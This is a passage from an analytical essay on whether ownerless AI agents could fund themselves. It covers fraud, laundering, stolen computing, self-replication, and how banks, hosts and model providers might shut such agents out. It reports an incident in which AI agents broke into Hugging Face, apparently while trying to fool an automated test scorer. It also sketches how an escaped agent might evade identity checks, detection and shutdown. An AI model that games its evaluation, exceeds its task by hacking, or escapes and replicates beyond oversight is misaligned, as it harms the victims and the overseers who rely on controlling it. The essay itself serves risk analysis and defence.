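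Criminals who want to avoid such freezes can now hire professional launderers. Criminals of all kinds laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The 2020 total was $10 billion. The networks advertise on the messaging service Telegram and use marketplaces that hold the customer's money in escrow, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. When the US cut off Huione, one of the largest marketplaces, from its financial system, the launderers moved to others.

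This weakens the argument that an agent would lack the necessary contacts. It wouldn't have to recruit and manage mules if it could pay a specialist who cares only about the fee. The eightfold growth in volume also suggests that laundering is less scarce than it was in 2010, though launderers' fees would be better evidence. Escrow gives the agent some protection against a launderer who keeps the money, but the agent has little other recourse. Launderers have more reason to cheat an agent that might disappear tomorrow than a gang that can threaten them and brings repeat business.

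### Has any of this been the work of an agent without an owner?

People run the operations described in these official accounts. The prosecutors who announced the $700 million had charged two Chinese nationals. According to Burns Koven, payments to investment scams have dropped noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year since about 2022, whereas an agent working by itself would have no reason to stop for the holiday.

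In 2025 the FBI classed 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported. These complaints show that AI played some part in a crime, but not that an AI committed it without a person. The statistics would also be a poor way to detect a rogue agent, because people who lose money to a stranger online usually can't tell whether the stranger was an AI acting on its own. An investigator who traced the money without finding a person couldn't be sure either, since a human thief who hides well leaves the same trail.

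The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's computers. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* wrote that all the hacking agents seen until then had run on centrally provided machines, and predicted that the first self-replicating worm based on a language model would appear outside the laboratory by July 2027.

### Stolen computing power

Such a worm would change the argument more than any new fraud, because an agent on stolen machines pays nothing for computing. In the earlier example of lawful work, the agent spends a dollar on computing for each attempt. Without that expense, its cost per success falls from $3.25 to 75 cents. It could then undercut the lawful firm, whose cost is $2.50, despite having a weaker model. Theft would therefore help the agent in lawful work as well as in crime, as long as hiding on stolen machines did not cost much more than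 hiding on rented ones.

A rogue agent might not need any income, since it only has to take over new machines faster than people remove its copies. Higher hosting costs and low prices don't affect whether it can do that. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models copied themselves from machine to machine in laboratory tests.

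Some competition would remain, because human criminals want the same machines. Insecure computers are also a shared resource, like the fishing grounds in Herley and Florêncio's analogy. In their model, each stolen dollar can remove more than one dollar from the pool, because victims become more careful. Similarly, one detected break-in may lead thousands of owners to fix the same weakness.

If an agent takes over rented GPUs, the customer renting them still pays the bill, and so has a reason to investigate. With eight GPUs at four dollars an hour each, the customer loses the use of $768 worth of computing a day, or about $23,000 a month. If the customer was already using those GPUs, that work slows down or stops. Ordinary malware can stay hidden for a long time partly because it uses so little of the machine. An agent could use a smaller model to attract less attention, but it would then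 be less capable of earning money, breaking into the next machine or noticing that somebody had started to look for it.

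## Can platforms, payment firms and computing providers shut such agents out?

An agent that earns money by trading needs customers, accounts, a way to take payment, a model and a machine to run it on, and the companies that provide these can refuse to serve it. An agent that steals computing power can run without anyone's permission.

A refusal only hurts an agent if it can't get the service elsewhere. If each company of a certain type independently has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a customer it should have refused, an agent that can try 100 of them has an 87 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one, compared with 6 per cent if it can try only three. Exclusion should therefore work best for services that have few suppliers and are slow to replace.

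### Accounts and customers

Websites test new users with phone codes and CAPTCHAs, and close accounts that look suspicious. The OpenLife agents had a lot of trouble with these checks, but specialists get past them cheaply. In the early 2010s, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, or about four cents each. They worked out how to recognise accounts registered by the same seller, and detected millions more with Twitter's help. Immediately afterwards, 90 per cent of the accounts they bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later, only 50 per cent were. The sellers had not changed their prices, so the cost of a working account rose from four cents to about 40, then fell to eight within two weeks.

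An account with a good record is much harder to replace. A marketplace can keep a seller's history, require a verified means of payment or business documents, and ban anyone who cheats. A ban is hard to escape if the marketplace ties each account to a real person, but whether the law requires it to identify its sellers depends on the country and on what they sell. An agent without an owner can abandon its name at any time, and customers who know this have less reason to trust it.

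Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the temptation. A seller's reputation has a level $F$, which is how well customers have rated it, and a maturity $M$, which is how much evidence the rating rests on. Together they determine $v(F,M)$, the amount of business that customers entrust to the seller. At any moment the seller can carry on honestly, or it can take some of the money it is handling and start again from a worse position, at a direct cost $\kappa^R$. In simplified form, honesty pays when

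$$V(F,M) - V_0 + \kappa^R + S \;\geq\; \phi\, v(F,M)$$

Here $V(F,M)$ is the value of future earnings with the seller's present reputation, $V_0$ is their value after starting over, $S$ is any deposit the seller forfeits by cheating, and $\phi$ is the share of the business that the seller can steal. The left side is what the seller loses by cheating, and the right side is what it gains.

Suppose an established agent makes a profit of $20 a day, while a newcomer makes $5 a day until it has built a reputation, which takes 60 days. Starting over costs the agent $900 in lost profit and, say, $10 for new accounts, so it does better by staying honest unless it can steal more than $910. If it could rebuild its reputation in ten days, that threshold would fall to $160. The risk of a lawsuit also deters human owners from cheating. A rogue agent has no owner to sue, so even an honest one may have to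 accept smaller jobs or lower prices than a company with the same rating.

The agent could reassure customers by putting down a deposit, known as staking, but Gatta and colleagues point out that this also makes honest work more expensive. The extra cost could stop an agent that must pay for its own copies from spreading. If an agent has a surplus of $12 a day and each copy costs $24 to start, it can launch one every two days. If each copy also needs a $500 deposit, the wait is 44 days, and few copies will last that long if providers find them after eight days on average. Several copies could trade under one name and share a deposit, but then one ban would stop them all.

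Agents that can't get into marketplaces with identity checks can use open ones. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, provides public registries in which any agent can create an identity and collect reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, looking in particular for Sybil behaviour, in which one party poses as many parties.

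| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and at least one working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers showing coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after the researchers discarded suspected Sybils' feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the reviews referred to a verifiable transaction, and manipulating a score cost next to nothing. A rogue agent could fake a good record there as easily as anyone else, but a sensible customer would ignore it. Distrust may be one reason sellers on the x402 payment system earn so little, but the first row of the table suggests a simpler reason: most registered agents have nothing to sell.

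Escrow lets an agent without a reputation earn money, provided that somebody can judge its work. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, a program on the blockchain holds the customer's money until an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. This arrangement suits short jobs whose results a program can check, which are also the jobs where a weak model is at the least disadvantage.

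### Cutting off card payments

The best evidence that refusing service can put sellers out of business comes from email spam. For the 2011 study "Click Trajectories", Levchenko and colleagues followed links in spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They placed orders and recorded who registered the sellers' web addresses, hosted their sites and processed their card payments.

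The sellers could replace most of these services within hours. A new web address cost less than a dollar, and they could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. They had far fewer banks to choose from. The 76 purchases for which the researchers had payment details went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks.

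*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in online crime. Accounts and computers are cheap and plentiful, but ways to collect money are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to expand. Criminals therefore end up moving money from large numbers of fake accounts through the same few channels, where investigators can connect the accounts. Investigators could likewise connect copies of a rogue agent that shared a bank account.

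A follow-up study tested the effect of attacking the weak point. Between early 2011 and mid-2012, the researchers kept buying from the same networks of sellers while brand owners complained to the card companies about particular merchant accounts. Nearly all of these accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a network after one of its accounts had fallen out of use.

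| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but drug sellers were no more likely to stop selling after a complaint than without one. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks hold back part of a merchant's takings to cover refunds, and a seller who left in a hurry could forfeit more than $1 million.

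Software sellers fared worse. The software maker behind the complaints, which Savage (2013) names as Microsoft, targeted every network and then each new account the networks opened, so banks had no reason to take them on. Savage reports that 90 per cent of the networks selling pirated software closed and that new ones soon failed. Those still in business refused to sell Microsoft products. The complaints may not have been the only cause, since a Latvian bank that some of the sellers used collapsed at about the same time. The last column of the table also covers only 16 accounts.

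Suppose a rogue agent takes in $100 a day and spends $70. Its bank withholds 10 per cent of its income and keeps that money when it closes the account. The agent therefore makes $20 a day while an account is open. If it needs ten days to open another account and its expenses continue, it loses $700 each time, so it breaks even only if each account lasts at least 35 days. Closing its accounts every month would eventually bankrupt it.

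However, Microsoft could recognise its targets by what they sold. An agent that translates manuals sells nothing illegal, and a test purchase wouldn't reveal that it has no owner. No brand owner is likely to pay for a campaign against it either. The more useful control is for the bank to ask who owns the business before opening an account. American banks have had to identify their customers for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act. An agent would need false papers or a cooperative human to pass this check, and would need them again whenever it lost the account.

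### What cryptocurrency has changed

A seller who takes cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank, but may lose customers who pay through one. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied VDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal, VDOS switched to Bitcoin. Its leaked customer database, covering July 2014 to July 2016, shows that customers who had been paying by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

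Cryptocurrency is more familiar now, and victims of investment scams often send it because the scammer tells them to. For lawful work the old finding probably still holds to some extent, because a small business that wants a manual translated expects to pay by card. Other AI agents don't have that expectation, but the market for trade between them is tiny.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when an agent can support itself entirely with cryptocurrency. Their review, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, was first published in June 2026 and comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic group. They call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent doing a job for a customer might escape and copy itself.

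An ordinary platform can suspend an agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. Allen and colleagues note that nobody can do either on a decentralised system, where payments are final. A bad reputation comes too late to prevent the harm that causes it, and the agent may have no known identity to attach it to.

The law has a similar gap, because American financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In 2013 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, issued guidance that counts exchanges as money transmitters but not people who merely spend their own coins. An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency from its own wallet doesn't need to use an exchange. In 2019 FinCEN extended the definition to mixers, services that hide where coins came from. Prosecutors later brought cases over a mixer called Tornado Cash, arguing that keeping it going amounted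 to running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues write that it is unclear whom such enforcement would reach if no human directs an agent's transactions.

One proposal is to limit how much and how often an agent can spend, and to add circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending looks abnormal. These measures would help with an agent that has an owner or depends on a particular service. An agent with its own keys could move its money to a service that doesn't impose them.

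"Unstoppable" describes a possible future threat, and the review does not report that any such agent exists. Authorities can also police cryptocurrency more than the term implies, and those in America have restrained $700 million in scam cases. More importantly, even if nobody can seize or freeze an agent's wallet, the agent still runs on a computer that somebody owns and can switch off.

Allen and colleagues think models cannot yet copy themselves to outside computers, and cite the RepliBench tests, in which models struggled particularly with identity verification. Air and colleagues have since reported that open models copied themselves between machines in a laboratory, but those models broke into the machines, and identity checks only obstruct agents that buy their hosting.

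### Refusing access to the best models

The developers of closed models can see what an agent is asking their model to do, which a bank or a landlord cannot. In a discussion of the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* early in 2026, its author gave this as a major reason not to expect much harm from the first self-replicating agents. The author argued that open models were too far behind to do long tasks well, so an agent would need one of the few closed models that could do them to survive. The handful of companies selling those models would then be in a very powerful position to intervene.

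Another participant objected that an agent that can switch providers or fall back on an open model can't be stopped this way. The essay's author agreed that stopping agents would become much harder once the population of agents was diverse. Agents able to run on open weights would generally do so because that would make them harder to shut down.

How long this control lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag was about seven months in UK AISI's long simulated attacks. If it is the same for the work of staying in business, and closed models become good enough to support themselves in January, open models will be good enough by about August. Developers could use those months to learn what such agents look like and warn banks and hosting companies. After August, an agent they ban could switch to an adequate open model and lose only the advantage of using a better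 one. That loss might still ruin it in trading or competitive bidding, but it would matter much less in routine work.

Companies that host open models and charge by the token can also refuse to serve an agent. There are many such companies, so an agent refused by one can probably find another. If they all refused, it would have to rent GPUs and run the model itself, which would cost more because it would lose the savings from processing many customers' requests together. Hosting companies could therefore make an agent unprofitable without finding the machine it moved to.

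### Can anyone rent a GPU?

Ngo thought it would be relatively easy to stop rogue agents from paying for computing power, and that the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. Others in the discussion replied that stopping them would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a server with eight GPUs. Rough estimates suggested that a model too large for one such server might run on several joined by an ordinary data-centre connection, though the connection would be close to its limit. If so, an agent wouldn't need the specialised clusters that are easiest to watch. Wijk added that if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might adopt laxer rules, perhaps to attract skilled AI workers frustrated by the controls.

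The only direct evidence in the exchange came from the participant who had rented three eight-GPU servers without an identity check. This is one person's experience from 2024, and is weak evidence of how many companies would do the same. He may also have paid by card, in which case a bank had already checked his identity for the hosting company. An agent needs a host that doesn't check identity and also accepts a form of payment the agent can get, and presumably fewer hosts do both.

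As of late 2026, the United States appears to have no general rule in force requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes one that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would make American providers of rented computing, and their foreign resellers, verify who their customers are, monitor them and report to the government. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026 by a company that sells identity checks, still treats the rule as unfinished. Providers would have a year to comply once the rule was final, so even one issued in December 2026 would not bind them until the end of 2027.

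The rules that have taken effect are about China and other rivals of the United States. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from January 2026. The buyer must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

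A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China and certain other countries. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule is meant to prevent foreign companies from getting around existing export restrictions, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

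The rule could hinder rogue agents as a side effect. Exporters are supposed to record how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who ultimately owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the exporter has to treat this as a red flag, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that wants American chips therefore has a reason to ask its customers who owns them, and an agent with no owner couldn't truthfully give an acceptable answer.

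But the rule gives data centres little reason to examine small customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One eight-GPU server is about 1 per cent of the threshold, which counts only computing power that goes to companies from the listed countries. Even if it also applied to rogue agents, they could rent 90 such servers and stay below it, at a cost of about $25 million a year at four dollars per GPU per hour.

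Governments are also starting to look for large concentrations of hardware. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. Such disclosures might expose a secret data centre, but regulators could not use them to tell an agent renting one server from a data centre's other customers.

Ngo's claim that growth makes agents visible is more convincing for a population that needs many accounts. Suppose each account has a 5 per cent chance of leading investigators to the whole network. A group with ten accounts would then have a 60 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and a group with 90 would have a 1 per cent chance. Wijk's separate cells would limit the damage from each discovery, but only if each cell had its own money, identities and hosts. Each cell would then have to get through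 the identity checks by itself.

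## Does AI help online attackers or defenders more?

A rogue agent that makes money through fraud or runs on stolen machines can avoid most identity checks, but its attacks still have to succeed. Sceptics expect these attacks to fail because companies and governments can spend more on defence than the agents can spend on attack. How much that spending achieves depends on the offence-defence balance, which *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them.

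One way to measure the offense-defense balance is to divide what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker can get in for $1 million, the ratio is three. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Each kind of attack has its own balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the term, including the extent of the damage, and concludes that asking which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful.

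### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio changes as both sides spend more. For example, extending a wall from half a border to the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as effective, because an invader can no longer go round it.

They apply this idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Their efforts, $A$ and $D$, are the numbers of flaws they would expect to find, and defenders repair every flaw they find. The expected number left for attackers to use is

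$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

If there are 100 flaws and each side's effort is 10, attackers find ten flaws. Defenders have probably found one of those, which leaves nine usable. If both efforts rise to 50, attackers have 25 usable flaws. At 90 they have nine again, and at 100 they have none. Better AI tools act like an increase in effort on both sides, so they could help attackers for some years before they help defenders.

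The model leaves out new flaws. If developers introduce them faster than anyone finds the old ones, defenders never reach the part of the curve that favours them. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same ones. That overlap is a disadvantage for a rogue agent running on an open-weight AI model, because defenders can download the same AI model and will probably find many of the same flaws if they use it to look.

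Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other deception to future work. Fraud seems closer to another of their examples, in which an attacker fires $A$ missiles at a ship and the defender launches $D$ interceptors. If each interceptor destroys its target with probability $P$, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability $Q$, the expected number of hits is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}$$

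Doubling both $A$ and $D$ doubles the number of hits. Similarly, if criminals send a million fraudulent messages, filters stop 99 per cent and one in a thousand of the rest succeeds, there are ten victims. If AI lets the criminals send ten million messages and the filters still stop 99 per cent, there are 100. These frauds rely on people's willingness to trust a stranger, which nobody can fix permanently the way a developer can fix a software flaw.

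Filters have an advantage over interceptors, since a filter that has learned to recognise a fraudulent message can block every copy. But attackers can easily use AI to word each message differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also points out that stronger models may give defenders little advantage in a field where performance is near its ceiling. If a fraudulent message reads exactly like a real one, no filter can catch it from the wording alone. Defenders then need other evidence, such as the sender's history or the account that will receive the money.

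### When does an attempt pay?

The expected profit from one attempt at fraud or intrusion is

$$\pi = p\,g - c$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $g$ is the gain from a success and $c$ is the cost of an attempt. The attempt pays when $p$ is greater than $c/g$. If a success brings in $1,000 and an attempt costs $1, the attacker makes money when more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, or 0.1 per cent. If automation cuts the cost to five cents, anything above one in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, is enough. Defenders who had just managed to make the attack unprofitable would have to cut its success rate twentyfold to keep it so.

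*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition for the share of attacks that defenders must block. If every attack they miss succeeds, defenders had to block 99.9 per cent of attacks before automation and must now block 99.995 per cent.

This doesn't necessarily take twenty times the effort. For a typical fraud to work, the message has to reach the victim, the victim has to believe it, the bank has to let the payment through and the thief has to get the money out. Halving the chance of success at each stage cuts the overall chance to one-sixteenth.

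Defenders can also reduce the gain. The freezes that the FBI requested from banks in 2025 stopped about 59 per cent of the money involved. If thieves lost that share of every theft, the $1,000 gain would shrink to about $415. The attack would then need a success rate of 0.012 per cent to break even, so defenders would have to cut the original rate only about eightfold. Automation leaves some costs unchanged. If each attempt uses up a fake account that costs eight cents, the attempt costs 13 cents in total even when the computing costs only five.

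An agent that rents its own hardware can get its cost per attempt this low only by making many attempts. With one GPU at $24 a day, it needs 480 attempts a day to bring the cost of each down to five cents. At a success rate of 0.005 per cent, it would wait an average of 42 days for its first $1,000 and spend $1,000 in that time. More than a third of such agents would still have earned nothing after 42 days, so an agent without savings would probably not last long enough to find out whether its fraud was profitable. An agent with an eight-GPU server at $768 a day would need more than 15,000 attempts a day, which would make it easier to notice.

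Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains why attackers have rarely bothered with little-used software. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose an attacker can make ten cents per user. Attacking the popular program would bring in $1 million, and attacking the obscure one $1,000. If finding and exploiting a flaw in the obscure program costs $5,000, nobody will do it, but if AI cuts the cost to $500, somebody might. A rogue agent could face less competition for such targets, at least until criminals' agents reached them too.

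### What defenders have in their favour

Some defenders get the strongest models months before anyone can download an equivalent. UK AISI regards the lag in open-weight models' cyber skills as preparation time, which these defenders can use to fix weaknesses. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and is getting shorter.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* puts the number of organisations at eleven. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. A rogue agent that has to earn the money to rent its computing power by the hour could not spend a comparable amount.

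Defenders can also share what they learn. When a program's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Fort, who works at the security company Aisle, reports that by April 2026 its AI system had found more than 180 flaws in over 30 projects, all confirmed by outsiders. They included 15 in OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the web uses. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives a later total of more than 200 found and fixed. These figures come from a vendor, and they measure repairs by developers, which users may take months to install.

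*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how finding and repairing flaws work together. In this model the defender invests first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. The attacker gives up when

$$m\,\mu \geq \frac{v\,r}{c_A}$$

where $m$ is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws, $\mu$ is the rate of repair, $v$ is what a successful attack is worth, $r$ is the productivity of the attacker's search and $c_A$ is its cost. If AI makes the search twenty times cheaper, the left side has to grow twentyfold to keep the attacker out. The defender can achieve this by both discovering and repairing flaws about 4.5 times as fast.

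Defenders can also take away some of the speed that AI gives attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) mentions requiring a person's approval for risky actions, slowing down transfers and locking accounts. If a bank holds a payment for 24 hours, even an agent that works a thousand times faster than a person has to wait. Many attackers already work more slowly than they could to avoid setting off alarms.

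But progress in defence can help attackers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expects attackers to benefit sooner, partly because they can adapt tools built for defence or ordinary work. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), investing more in defence increases an attacker's return on AI, because the attacker's AI has more defence to undermine.

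More attacks would be poor evidence that defenders are losing. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, an attacker may at first work harder as defences improve, even though the chance of a break-in doesn't rise. Losses are a better measure, but the rise in losses reported to the FBI could mean that criminals made more attempts, succeeded more often or took more from each victim. Only a higher success rate would mean that defences had got worse at stopping attacks.

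### Poorly protected victims

All these advantages depend on people using them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, notes that the long-run advantage for defenders assumes that companies invest in defence. If an attacker invests and the victim doesn't, the attacker gains.

A company may also underinvest in security because much of the damage from a break-in falls on other people. Suppose a security system costs $100,000 and would prevent $300,000 of expected losses. If $220,000 of those losses would fall on customers whose details the thieves sell, the company would avoid only $80,000 of losses by buying the system, so it doesn't buy it. Defenders having more money won't solve this unless the law or a contract makes the company pay for more of the damage.

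An attacker does best by finding the weakest victims. Suppose a million small firms each have $1,000 to lose, and attacking a firm costs five cents. Attacks succeed 0.002 per cent of the time against 990,000 of the firms, and 0.1 per cent of the time against the other 10,000, which have neglected their defences. An attacker who can't tell the firms apart spends $50,000 attacking them all and takes only about $30,000, so the careful firms protect the careless ones by making the attack unprofitable. An attacker who can pick out the 10,000 weak firms in advance spends $500 and takes $10,000. AI could therefore help attackers a good deal by making it cheaper to choose victims, even if it didn't make any single attack more effective.

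### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face used AI to catch the agents that attacked it in July 2026. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached several internal systems over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

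Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones, and a pattern across several alerts revealed the intruders. The company removed them, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. By the company's own estimate, this reconstruction took hours instead of days.

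OpenAI was slower, although the agents were running on its own computers. Forlini reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that the company found evidence against its own agents the next day. (In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents on its systems.)

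During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues that such restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage as long as attackers can get capable models elsewhere. A financial analyst quoted in the same article wants AI companies to keep their safeguards and control who gets which capabilities.

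OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their models with the strongest cyber skills for members of such programmes, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Early access therefore helps only the defenders who are members, and companies that don't know about the programmes probably miss out.

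The case supports the view that capable defenders can stop strong AI attackers, even when one of the attackers' models is more advanced than any on the market. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and security staff, and the agents still obtained data and credentials before it stopped them. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day, which suggests its response that weekend was slower. Most small businesses have no security staff to alert. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions, such as giving each program only the access it needs and using credentials that expire quickly. If that advice is right, the main obstacle to better defence is getting organisations to do what security specialists already recommend.

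The breach is not evidence that rogue agents could support themselves, because OpenAI paid for the computing and gave some of the agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy. METR and Redwood Research, which analysed the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer marked their test so that they could fool it. That information would not have helped them pay for computing.

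### Could a cheap open model do the same work?

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that many models could have carried out the attack. He believes that a smaller open model can equal a frontier model if it has a sophisticated harness, the software that determines what the model sees and does. He also believes that any technical lead American companies have is only a few months. He concludes that restricting access to models is futile and that defenders need the best AI available. If he is right about harnesses, using a weaker model handicaps a rogue agent less than sceptics assume.

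Schneier relies partly on Aisle's work, in which Fort took flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos with finding, extracted the relevant code and showed it to small and open models. All eight models in one test recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Most of them missed a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The models also raised false alarms. When Aisle showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly judged it safe every time.

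Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a large program. Fort acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the open models could have found and exploited the flaws on their own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* criticises the study for giving the models so much help. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), three flagship models and two open ones had to search whole files, and none found either of two flaws from Anthropic's announcement without very revealing hints. Semgrep and Aisle both have a commercial interest in the subject, and Aisle sells the kind of system that its study concludes matters more than the model.

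UK AISI's tests are more independent. They support Schneier's claim that the lead is a matter of months more than they support his claim that open models can equal the best closed ones. The institute didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so they might do somewhat better with a good harness. But its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a company like Hugging Face.

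A better harness would help a rogue agent's competitors as well as the agent. Fort attributes the value of these systems to the security expertise built into them, and organised criminals can hire experts more easily than an agent in hiding can. The agent also faces defences that companies built to stop those criminals. Suppose these defences hold the best-equipped gangs to a 0.005 per cent success rate, at which a five-cent attempt breaks even. An agent that spends the same amount per attempt but succeeds half as often loses an average of 2.5 cents each time.

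## If rogue agents stay a small part of the economy, is the added risk small?

The low-harm claim is that rogue agents would do little damage beyond what would happen anyway. This could be false even if the agents stay few and poor. Their share of income or computing power doesn't measure the damage they do to other people, which can be much larger than what they earn. The claim also depends on what "would happen anyway" means. AI policy researchers discuss this as marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and defences.

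### A six-step test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much risk open models add. It covers deliberate misuse by people and excludes AI takeover scenarios in a footnote, but the steps still help in thinking about an unsponsored agent.

1. Threat identification: the analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method. "Rogue agents" is too broad, because an agent that translates manuals and one that steals GPUs have little in common. Take an agent that runs investment scams from a rented server and pays the rent with its victims' money.
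2. Existing risk: the analyst asks how much of this harm there is without open models. Victims reported $8.65 billion of losses from investment fraud to the FBI in 2025, and the operations that officials have described had people running them.
3. Existing defences: filters and frozen payments stop a fraud whoever is behind it. The threat of prison does not deter an agent that has no owner.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: there is very little for this agent. Most agents left to earn their keep have lost money, and crime statistics can't distinguish an agent acting alone from a person who hides well.
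5. Ease of defending against new risks: nobody can recall a model's weights, but hosting companies and payment firms can make it harder for an agent to use them.
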